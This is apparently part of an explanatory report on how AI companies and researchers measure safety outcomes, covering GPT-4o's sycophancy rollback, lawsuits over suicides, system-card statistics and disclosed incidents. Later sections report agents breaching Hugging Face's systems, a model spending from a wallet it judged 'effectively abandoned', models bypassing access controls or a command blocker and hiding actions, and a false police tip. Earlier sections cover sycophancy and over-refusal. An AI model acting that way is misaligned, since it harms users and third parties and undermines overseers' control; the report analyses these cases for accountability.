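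An A/B test shows only what the company chooses to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones intended to make better use of memory and user feedback. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

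Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mostly on people trying to misuse the model. The company launched the model because of the users' positive response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

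The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI needed a measure that could get worse while users' ratings improved. A larger A/B test would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked the model. OpenAI's monitoring after launch caught the flattery quickly because it was widespread and easy to notice. A dangerous answer that appears a few times in 100,000 replies could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

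OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

Three months later, OpenAI reported that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. The figures came from random samples of replies in early A/B tests. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the two models were in use at the same time. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o rather than the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement was more than a recovery from the April mistake.

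The average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell by a similar amount, 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. But OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward during training, so the model may partly have learned to get good scores from the grader. The company called the A/B figures preliminary and gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

Outside measurements also show an improvement, but suggest it was smaller. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play a user through 14 conversations of 20 turns with each version of ChatGPT, and research assistants graded every reply. The average intensity of sycophancy fell 53%, from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. These were difficult conversations, many about delusions or conspiracy theories, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

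The results also depended somewhat on how the researchers accessed the model. Through the API, the same scores fell 61%, from 1.98 to 0.77. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that the study did not test whether this difference between the API and ChatGPT was statistically significant for sycophancy.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy another way and still found it in every model tested. It covered 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026, and all of them gave more considerations in favour of the user's initial leaning than against it. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, and no significant trend in flattery or agreement.

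This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, which compare two models from one company and come from real conversations. But it shows that the results depend heavily on how sycophancy is defined, because a model can stop praising its users and still give them mostly reasons to do what they already had in mind.

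## Whether fewer bad responses mean fewer people harmed

OpenAI estimates that undesired responses about self-harm fell by 65%. Calculating how many injuries this prevented would require knowing how many people had risky conversations and how often a bad answer leads to an injury. OpenAI has published enough to roughly estimate the number of people. How often bad answers lead to injuries is much harder to measure, and the evidence is scattered across trials, personal accounts and court cases.

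### From a rate to a number of people

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to The Keyword, a technology news site. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or about 1.2 million people a week, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's later announcement, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, reports more than 1 billion weekly users. If the share stayed the same, at least 1.5 million of them would show such signs each week.

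Growth in use offsets part of any improvement:

new number of undesired responses ÷ old number = (1 − fall in rate) × growth factor for exposure

Exposure here means the number of replies ChatGPT gives in risky conversations. If exposure grew by 25%, in line with the number of users, there would be about 0.44 times as many undesired responses as before (0.35 × 1.25), a fall of 56% instead of 65%. Exposure would have to grow to about 2.9 times its earlier level (1 ÷ 0.35) to cancel the gain.

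The number of users has not grown nearly that much, but exposure also depends on how much each person writes. If each person in crisis also sent twice as many messages, exposure would grow 2.5-fold and undesired responses would fall by only an eighth. The calculation assumes that later models kept the whole improvement, which is uncertain given OpenAI's mixed results for GPT-5.1 and for the August 2026 update.

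### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot changes how people feel. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each with one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

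After adjustment for time spent talking, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own. The differences in loneliness were tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much participants vary. The team had registered its questions about format and topic in advance, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, which makes these comparisons more trustworthy than patterns noticed afterwards. But the format also affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time partly undoes the benefit of assigning the groups at random.

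In the trial's best-known result, people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked. Someone who became lonely during the month, perhaps after a breakup, might have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule this out. The same uncertainty affects observational research such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people.

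Loneliness also fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the change of season could explain the fall. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish at several institutions, included a comparison group without the app. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester but more steeply among people who had the app, and only that extra fall is evidence that the app worked. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, gave their comparison group daily word games for 21 days, which helps to separate the effect of a companion chatbot from the effect of having a daily activity.

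These trials compare formats, topics or whole products, but to test whether better responses help people, researchers have to vary the responses. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied them by adjusting a model's internal activity to change how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, the relationship-seeking AI temporarily lifted people's mood but had no lasting benefit for their wellbeing. A company that judged the model by how people felt straight after a chat would have overestimated its benefits.

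In *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic and sensitive to trauma, GPT-4 without those instructions, or a waiting list. Only the instructions differed between the two GPT-4 groups, and the researchers credit them, rather than the model alone, with a critical role in the benefits they found. A company would need results like this to connect its training to people's wellbeing. However, each group had only about 20 women, so the result justifies a larger trial but doesn't reliably estimate the effect.

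None of these trials measured how many injuries a better model prevents. They relied mainly on questionnaires, and serious injuries are too rare to study in groups of this size. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the minimum, so their experience is weak evidence about what happens to someone in crisis who writes for hours.

### Medical records and personal accounts

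Medical records measure harm more directly because they document diagnoses, injuries and hospital stays. They could show, for example, whether psychiatric admissions among a clinic's patients changed after a new model came out. But records include chatbot use only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks, and they rarely contain the conversations. Researchers would need patients' permission to link their records to their conversations. The study of depression and ChatGPT histories described earlier made a similar link, but with a questionnaire instead of medical records.

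*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey responses from people who said that chatbot use had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. The responses were collected between August 2025 and February 2026. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Many respondents also described intensive use and serious consequences at work or in relationships.

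Accounts like these can show developers how a chatbot might hurt someone and which specific behaviours to look for. They can't show how common the harm is, because the survey reached only people who believed harm had occurred and chose to report it. They also can't establish that the chatbot caused the delusions. A person who is becoming delusional may use a chatbot intensively because of the illness, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse by agreeing with them. That possibility matters to a company deciding what to fix, even if the chatbot didn't start the episode.

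Salmani and Lewis discuss two reported suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive conversations with companion chatbots. They say the accounts do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, but that whole conversations may reveal risks that are not visible in single replies. This is a reason to study complete conversations, including any attempts by the chatbot to direct the person to help.

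### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Two families' lawsuits have drawn particular attention to deaths after chatbot use. In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed suit in federal court in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that year at age 14. He had used Character.AI, which lets people talk with chatbots based on real or fictional characters. Garcia alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect conversations about suicide and sometimes reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Lawyers in the Character.AI cases also argued that Google shared responsibility because the service's founders had developed the underlying technology while working there.

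In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and suits by other families. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms (*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The settlement therefore did not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

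Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025. His family sued OpenAI, calling his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, discussed methods of suicide and validated his plans. It also says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

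OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 response, the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its safeguards, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The family's side replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted parts of the chats without enough context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

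Neither side's counts settle whether Raine would have survived if ChatGPT had responded as OpenAI intended. The 1,275 mentions could include messages that urged him to call a helpline, and 100 such messages would not cancel out a dangerous answer elsewhere. His earlier risk factors don't settle it either. They make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but a bad answer could also matter most to someone with those risk factors. Whether he would have survived depends on the sequence of the whole conversation and on events outside it.

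In February 2026, a California court combined 12 cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Raine's case. By December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. One central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. In a case against Character.AI, a court allowed claimants to treat the chatbot as a product because their claims concerned its design (eDiscovery Today, 2026).

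In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused a death. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

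A trial could provide better evidence than a news story or a survey. Lawyers can obtain full transcripts and internal documents, and each side can question the other's experts. But a verdict would concern one person, so it could establish that a chatbot contributed to a death without showing how often such deaths happen or whether they have become less common.

### Why incident counts are not rates

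The number of coordinated cases against OpenAI rose from 12 to 33 in ten months. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that lawyers expected at least 50. This growth doesn't mean that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because families may file months or years after a death, and publicity about one case can lead others to contact a lawyer.

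Incident databases collect reported events, often from the news, so their totals depend on both how many injuries occur and what share are reported. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 100 injuries in one year and the database records 5% of them, or five. The next year, a better model cuts injuries to 50, but press interest raises the recorded share to 30%, or 15 cases. Recorded cases would triple even though injuries had fallen by half.

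To turn a count of injuries into a rate, researchers need a denominator, such as the number of people who had risky conversations, and a consistent way of finding the injuries among them. They also need to know how many of those injuries would have happened anyway. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to any chatbot. Among a billion users, that would be 100,000 deaths a year, or about 1,900 a week. Some of those people would have discussed suicide with the chatbot shortly before they died, even if it had no effect on them.

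With the same numbers, if the chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause 1,000 more deaths a year. Ordinary year-to-year changes in suicide rates could easily hide an increase that small, so national statistics that show no increase are weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

One of the 33 suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The boy died in April 2026, about six months after OpenAI's October update. His death is not evidence that the update failed to reduce harm, because a 65% fall in undesired responses would still leave about a third of them. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT did not alert emergency services, and better answers alone would not have changed that.

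### Bad responses that do little harm, and misuse that moves elsewhere

Some undesired responses do little harm because the person can't make much use of them. This matters particularly for biology, where developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous agent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI assistance made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

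If a model's answers don't make novices more capable, blocking those answers prevents little harm from novices. A company could then report a large fall in dangerous biology answers while hardly reducing the danger. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. If half the participants had AI assistance and 30% of the others completed the tasks, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI assistance raised the completion rate to about 52%. The models also dated from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. The result is a good reason not to count every unsafe answer as an injury, but it does little to justify giving such answers.

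Harm can also continue after a model improves, because people who want to misuse it can switch to another. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack.

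Suppose a company's new training stops its model from helping with 1,000 attacks a month, and the attackers carry out 700 of them with an open model instead. The company would count 1,000 fewer cases of harmful help, but the number of attacks would fall by only 300. The agency's report doesn't measure how many attackers switched, so the true share could be much lower or higher than 70%. Attackers who switch may use worse tools or pay more, which has some value even when it doesn't stop them.

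Displacement is probably less of a problem with people in crisis than with criminals. Someone who writes about suicide in a chatbot they already use for homework isn't necessarily looking for the least protected system. But a person who finds the answers cold or repetitive may still move to another chatbot, and the first company would no longer see what happens to them. Its undesired-response rate might fall because the riskiest conversations were happening elsewhere.

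### Help that people lose

A chatbot can also do harm by withholding help. A person in distress who is refused help and given a phone number may call it, or may feel rejected and tell nobody else. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) makes this concern its central claim.

How much people lose depends on how much the chatbot would have helped them. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety who used a chatbot built for mental health. By week 10, depression symptoms had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety symptoms by 0.79, but 57% of participants were in a group that did not respond.

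The study had no comparison group, and Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, took part in it. People often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved without a chatbot. The Flourish trial had a comparison group, so it is better evidence that a chatbot can help, but it tested an app designed for wellbeing. Neither result shows that a general chatbot such as ChatGPT helps someone who is suicidal.

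Still, the possible benefit belongs in the calculation:

net injuries prevented = injuries avoided through better responses − injuries caused by lost help

Suppose a stricter model prevents two injuries among 1,000 people in distress, but also turns away 100 people whom the old model would have helped. If three of those 100 are injured as a result, the stricter model causes one more injury than it prevents. These numbers are invented, but a company that measures only undesired responses could not tell whether its own model causes more injuries than it prevents. It would detect part of the problem if it counted unhelpful refusals as undesired.

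External safeguards carry the same risk. Nolan reports that when Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in late 2025, lawyers for families suing the company worried about how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on its chatbots. They also questioned how the company would carry out the policy. The ban may still have been right, but a company that introduces one needs to follow the people who lose access as well as those who stay.

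### Data that would settle the question

The strongest test would randomly assign people to different models and compare how many in each group were injured. A company could do this during a gradual rollout if it followed both groups long enough to see who came to harm, including people who stopped using the chatbot.

Such a trial would have to be very large. If one in 1,000 people who have a risky conversation suffers a serious injury in the following months, and the new model prevents a fifth of those injuries, the company would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 people in total. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but learning what happened to them would be harder. Surveys miss people who have died or are too ill to answer, so researchers would need permission to link accounts to hospital and death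 records.

A cheaper option is a case-control study, which starts with people who have already come to harm. Researchers would compare their chat histories with those of similar people in comparable distress who were not injured. If 30 of 100 injured people had received a seriously undesired response, compared with 10 of 100 in the other group, the odds of having received one would be almost four times as high among the injured. This would be strong grounds for concern, but it would not prove that the responses caused the injuries. People in greater distress may write more, which gives the chatbot more chances to respond badly. The researchers would therefore also have to match the groups on how much they wrote and how severe their distress was beforehand.

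Companies could make both kinds of study more useful by publishing, as well as the percentage change, the number of distinct people who receive a seriously undesired response. That number would put an upper limit on the injuries that bad responses could have caused in the same period, provided that the company's graders had found all of those responses.

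## What AI companies report about safety outcomes

AI companies publish safety information such as test scores for responses to chosen prompts, the number of accounts banned for breaking the rules, and reports on individual incidents. None of these measures how many people were injured. The table below compares what OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and does not cover Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. A dash means that the table gives no example, though the company may publish one.

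| Kind of figure | OpenAI | Anthropic | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | System cards, with results by safety category | System cards | How often users meet the failure |
| Rates in live use | Share of users and messages with signs of a crisis | Sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations | Whether anyone came to harm |
| Forecasts later checked | Checked for GPT-5.4, but not for GPT-5.5 | — | Failures too rare to simulate |
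| Enforcement | — | 11.4 million banned accounts in six months | Misuse that nobody noticed |
| Incidents | 19 cases of agent misbehaviour | Unintended actions on real websites; selected cases of misuse | How often such events happen |
| Results after release | Undesired responses down 65–80% in October 2025 | — | How many injuries the change prevented |

An older comparison, the Stanford project *HELM Safety* (2024), does include Google and Meta. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results on five public safety benchmarks and found none for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each of Anthropic's three Claude 3 models had results on three of the five, but the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had results on only one. Although these models are long out of date, the comparison shows that nobody could rank companies by their safety scores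 because the companies had not published results on the same benchmarks.

### One result from the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test of how the model behaves in email, sales software and other office programs. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The score is the share of runs that end in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data.

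| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions, given to users by default, that tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before it buys something. Astra had 82% fewer bad outcomes than Sol without the policy and about 63% fewer with it, though the reduction in unauthorised payments with the policy was only 42%. The 82% is a fair measure of how much the model improved, but the smaller figures are closer to what a user would notice. The policy alone removed 57% of Sol's bad outcomes.

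OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or margins of error for these rates, so a reader can't tell whether the policy made any real difference to Astra. The same card does give margins for its jailbreak tests, such as a 95% confidence interval of 96.8% to 99.5% for Astra's score on the most severe biology prompts.

A reader also has to check which protections were on for each test. OpenAI ran the jailbreak and hard-prompt tests without its external safeguards, and it ran the deception tests without the standing instructions that discourage deception in its own products. The failure rates therefore describe the model without those protections rather than OpenAI's products.

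The reported reduction also depends on which flags are counted. The headline result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the same launch, is that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work. According to the full card, less serious flags fell by 30%, from 19.46% to 13.62% of tasks, and flags for searching for login credentials became more common. The card also includes a warning, absent from the overview, that evaluation awareness limits what these results mean.

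### Why companies replace old tests

On a test of 100 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance. Two models can therefore both score 100% even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

This problem led OpenAI to introduce its hard-prompt tests and, more recently, to drop two prompt-injection tests from earlier cards. Astra already scores close to the maximum on one of the newer tests, resisting 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

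There is a good case for continuing to run old safety tests alongside new ones, because a test that models already pass can still detect when a later model gets worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports perfect scores on the hard-prompt test for extremism for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI would have missed this drop if it had retired the test after the three perfect scores. The drop may be due to chance, because the test is so small that four failures would explain it.

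### Why scores from different cards don't match

OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change. The main score on the hard-prompt tests covered only what the model wrote in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, but was expanded to include what the model did in the Astra card that September. In July, OpenAI also merged its tests for hate and harassment and renamed its "violence" test "gore". A reader of an older card could easily mistake the "violence" test for one of help with violent crime, which is a separate category.

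Even the same model can get different scores within one card. In one test, a second model reviews risky commands and blocks one of the tested model's requests. On September 3, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs. On September 22, after slightly updating the test, it reported 7.3%. On the test with the off-limits target described earlier, Sol's attack rate rose from 55.4% to 59.6%.

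If a later model failed 5% of the time on the original version of the blocked-request test, it would seem almost a third better than Sol, which failed 7.3% of the time on the updated version, even though it had not improved at all. The safest comparison is between models in the same table, for which OpenAI runs the older models again. Even then, an older model may not be exactly the one people used at the time, because OpenAI tests the latest version of it.

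### Banned accounts

Enforcement figures reflect both what users did and what the company caught. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. Earlier editions reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for January to June 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (January 2026 edition).

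The first two figures could be used to claim that there were 37% fewer bans, and the last two that there were nearly eight times as many, but neither comparison shows whether misuse fell or rose. Anthropic doesn't report the number of active accounts alongside the bans, and a better detector produces more bans from the same amount of misuse. One person can also open thousands of accounts. In August 2025, the page described bans for breaking the usage policy, but by July 2026 it also covered breaches of the terms of service and of the rules about which countries can use Claude.

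Appeals give some idea of the harm from mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed, up from about 4% in late 2024. If 11% of all bans had been mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but it could be well above 42,000.

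The company also sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the same six months. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against known abuse material. These reports may help protect children, but they measure what people uploaded rather than how Claude responded.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. For selected cases of misuse, Anthropic tries to judge how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, based on the speed, scale and depth of what they did. The cases span seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and state surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Comparing harm with and without AI is the right approach, but because Anthropic chose the cases, they can't show how common such misuse is.

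### Incidents and how long they took to surface

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the models were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI linked the agents' activity to the breach on July 20 and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

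In September, OpenAI published six more cases of AI misbehaviour and promised to report such cases more systematically. Its new framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported 19 cases as of October 16. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newly disclosed cases all happened in June, but the company did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on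 hospital beds.

The hospital case shows one reason for the delays. An automated grader checking the model's work marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect instead of consistently flagging the behaviour. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and test runs and cut off live internet access during both. More monitoring should lengthen the list even if the models don't get worse.

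The dates are also weak evidence that OpenAI became much faster at finding and disclosing incidents. The most recent case happened on October 6 and was public within ten days, but a list published in mid-October can include only October incidents that were found quickly. Any that take three months to find will not appear until January. For the same reason, the cluster in May and June is weak evidence that misbehaviour declined afterwards.

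The list is also incomplete. In September, outside researchers documented that OpenAI's agents had made a reported 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar incidents is a reasonable way to choose instructive examples, but it means the list can't be used to count incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of an outside review of the Hugging Face breach. The review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

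Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9. It reports that during tests and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip went to spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

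Incident reports have an advantage over test scores because they describe events that affected real websites and organisations. They are most useful for working out causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records for investigators, and explains how an agent's written reasoning and use of tools can help show what went wrong. OpenAI's reports quote the models' reasoning. In the wallet case, the reasoning included the question of whether the model had permission and the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". Developers can write training examples to counter that kind of justification.

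Researchers outside the companies collect incidents too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what the user wanted. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to hide that. Like the companies' own lists, the catalogue has no denominator, so it can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen.

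### Checking a claim of "X% fewer"

A percentage reduction can mislead without the details behind it. Eight questions cover most of the ways this can happen, and the table applies them to a result from Anthropic described earlier. Chen and colleagues reported that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception. That amounts to about 85% fewer failures. The figure is approximate because the result is an average over several benchmarks.

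| Question | Answer for the 85% claim |
|---|---|
| Numerator: what counts as a failure? | Failing items on a set of deception benchmarks |
| Denominator: out of how many of what? | Benchmark items, not conversations |
| Baseline: fewer than what? | The same small open model before the new training |
| Grader: who or what decides? | Each benchmark's scoring rules |
| Time window: when, and for how long? | Soon after about half an hour of training, with no test after extensive further training |
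| Excluded traffic: whose conversations are missing? | Everyone's, since the study used no real traffic |
| Protections active: what else was running? | None, since the model was not part of a product |
| Uncertainty: how far could chance explain it? | The result is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it |

The claim holds up for a small model and a set of benchmarks, and Anthropic didn't extend it to people who use Claude.

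If a company gives the raw counts, a reader can estimate the uncertainty. For rare failures in two samples of the same size, with a failures in the new model and b in the old one, the 95% range for the ratio between them is roughly:

(a ÷ b) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra had 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. This is a 53% reduction, and the formula gives a range of 30% to 69%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, had 42 flags, compared with 66 for its comparison model. OpenAI reports this as 36% fewer, and the formula gives a range of 6% to 57%. These ranges are rough because the formula treats the two samples as independent, although both models replayed the same tasks. The ranges also account only for chance, not for evaluation awareness or failures the monitor may have missed.

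The questions about excluded traffic and active protections are the easiest to forget, because companies rarely put the answers next to the headline figure. OpenAI's forecasts, for example, leave out people who opt out of training. A company may have good reasons for such exclusions, but its percentage applies only to the conversations that remain.

### How much to disclose

Companies have real reasons to withhold some information. The most relevant conversations are among the most private that people have, and an example detailed enough to be useful might identify someone. Information about safeguards can also help attackers, so OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report. Its own testing supports this concern. The company reports that access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies helped testers find weaknesses more easily than they would have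 from the model's responses alone.

Changing definitions are another reason for caution. If OpenAI had compared its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates measured by a newer method, the comparison could have misled readers. But forcing the company to keep its old method would have been worse, because that method was less accurate.

These arguments justify withholding transcripts, the details of filters and the prompts that defeat them. They are much weaker reasons to withhold sample sizes, margins of error, the grader's error rates or the date someone discovered an incident. None of these would reveal a user's conversation or tell an attacker much. A company that changes its method can run both the old and new versions for one release, so that readers can see how much of any change in the results comes from the new method. OpenAI has promised to prioritize checking its forecasts in future system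 cards.

Openness can make a company look worse than its competitors. A company that publishes 19 incidents can draw bad press for each one, while a competitor with the same problems avoids it by not disclosing them. Critics add to the problem when they rank companies by how many incidents each one discloses. As long as companies decide what to report, the more open ones will be at a disadvantage, which is one argument for holding all of them to the same reporting rules.

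## Testing the companies' claims from outside

Companies choose which safety figures to publish, but anyone with an account can test a chatbot. Outside testers can't see other people's conversations, so they write their own prompts, usually about risky subjects, and count the bad responses. The failure rates they find tend to be far higher than the companies', which doesn't by itself mean that either side is wrong.

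### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had spent the previous five weeks testing ChatGPT on accounts that gave a teenager's age. It ran the same prompts again between August 25 and September 28. *ChatGPT for Teens*, from the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, compares the two rounds, which together used more than 4,000 prompts. The comparison is better evidence about a change than a single round of testing, which can only show how a product behaves at one moment.

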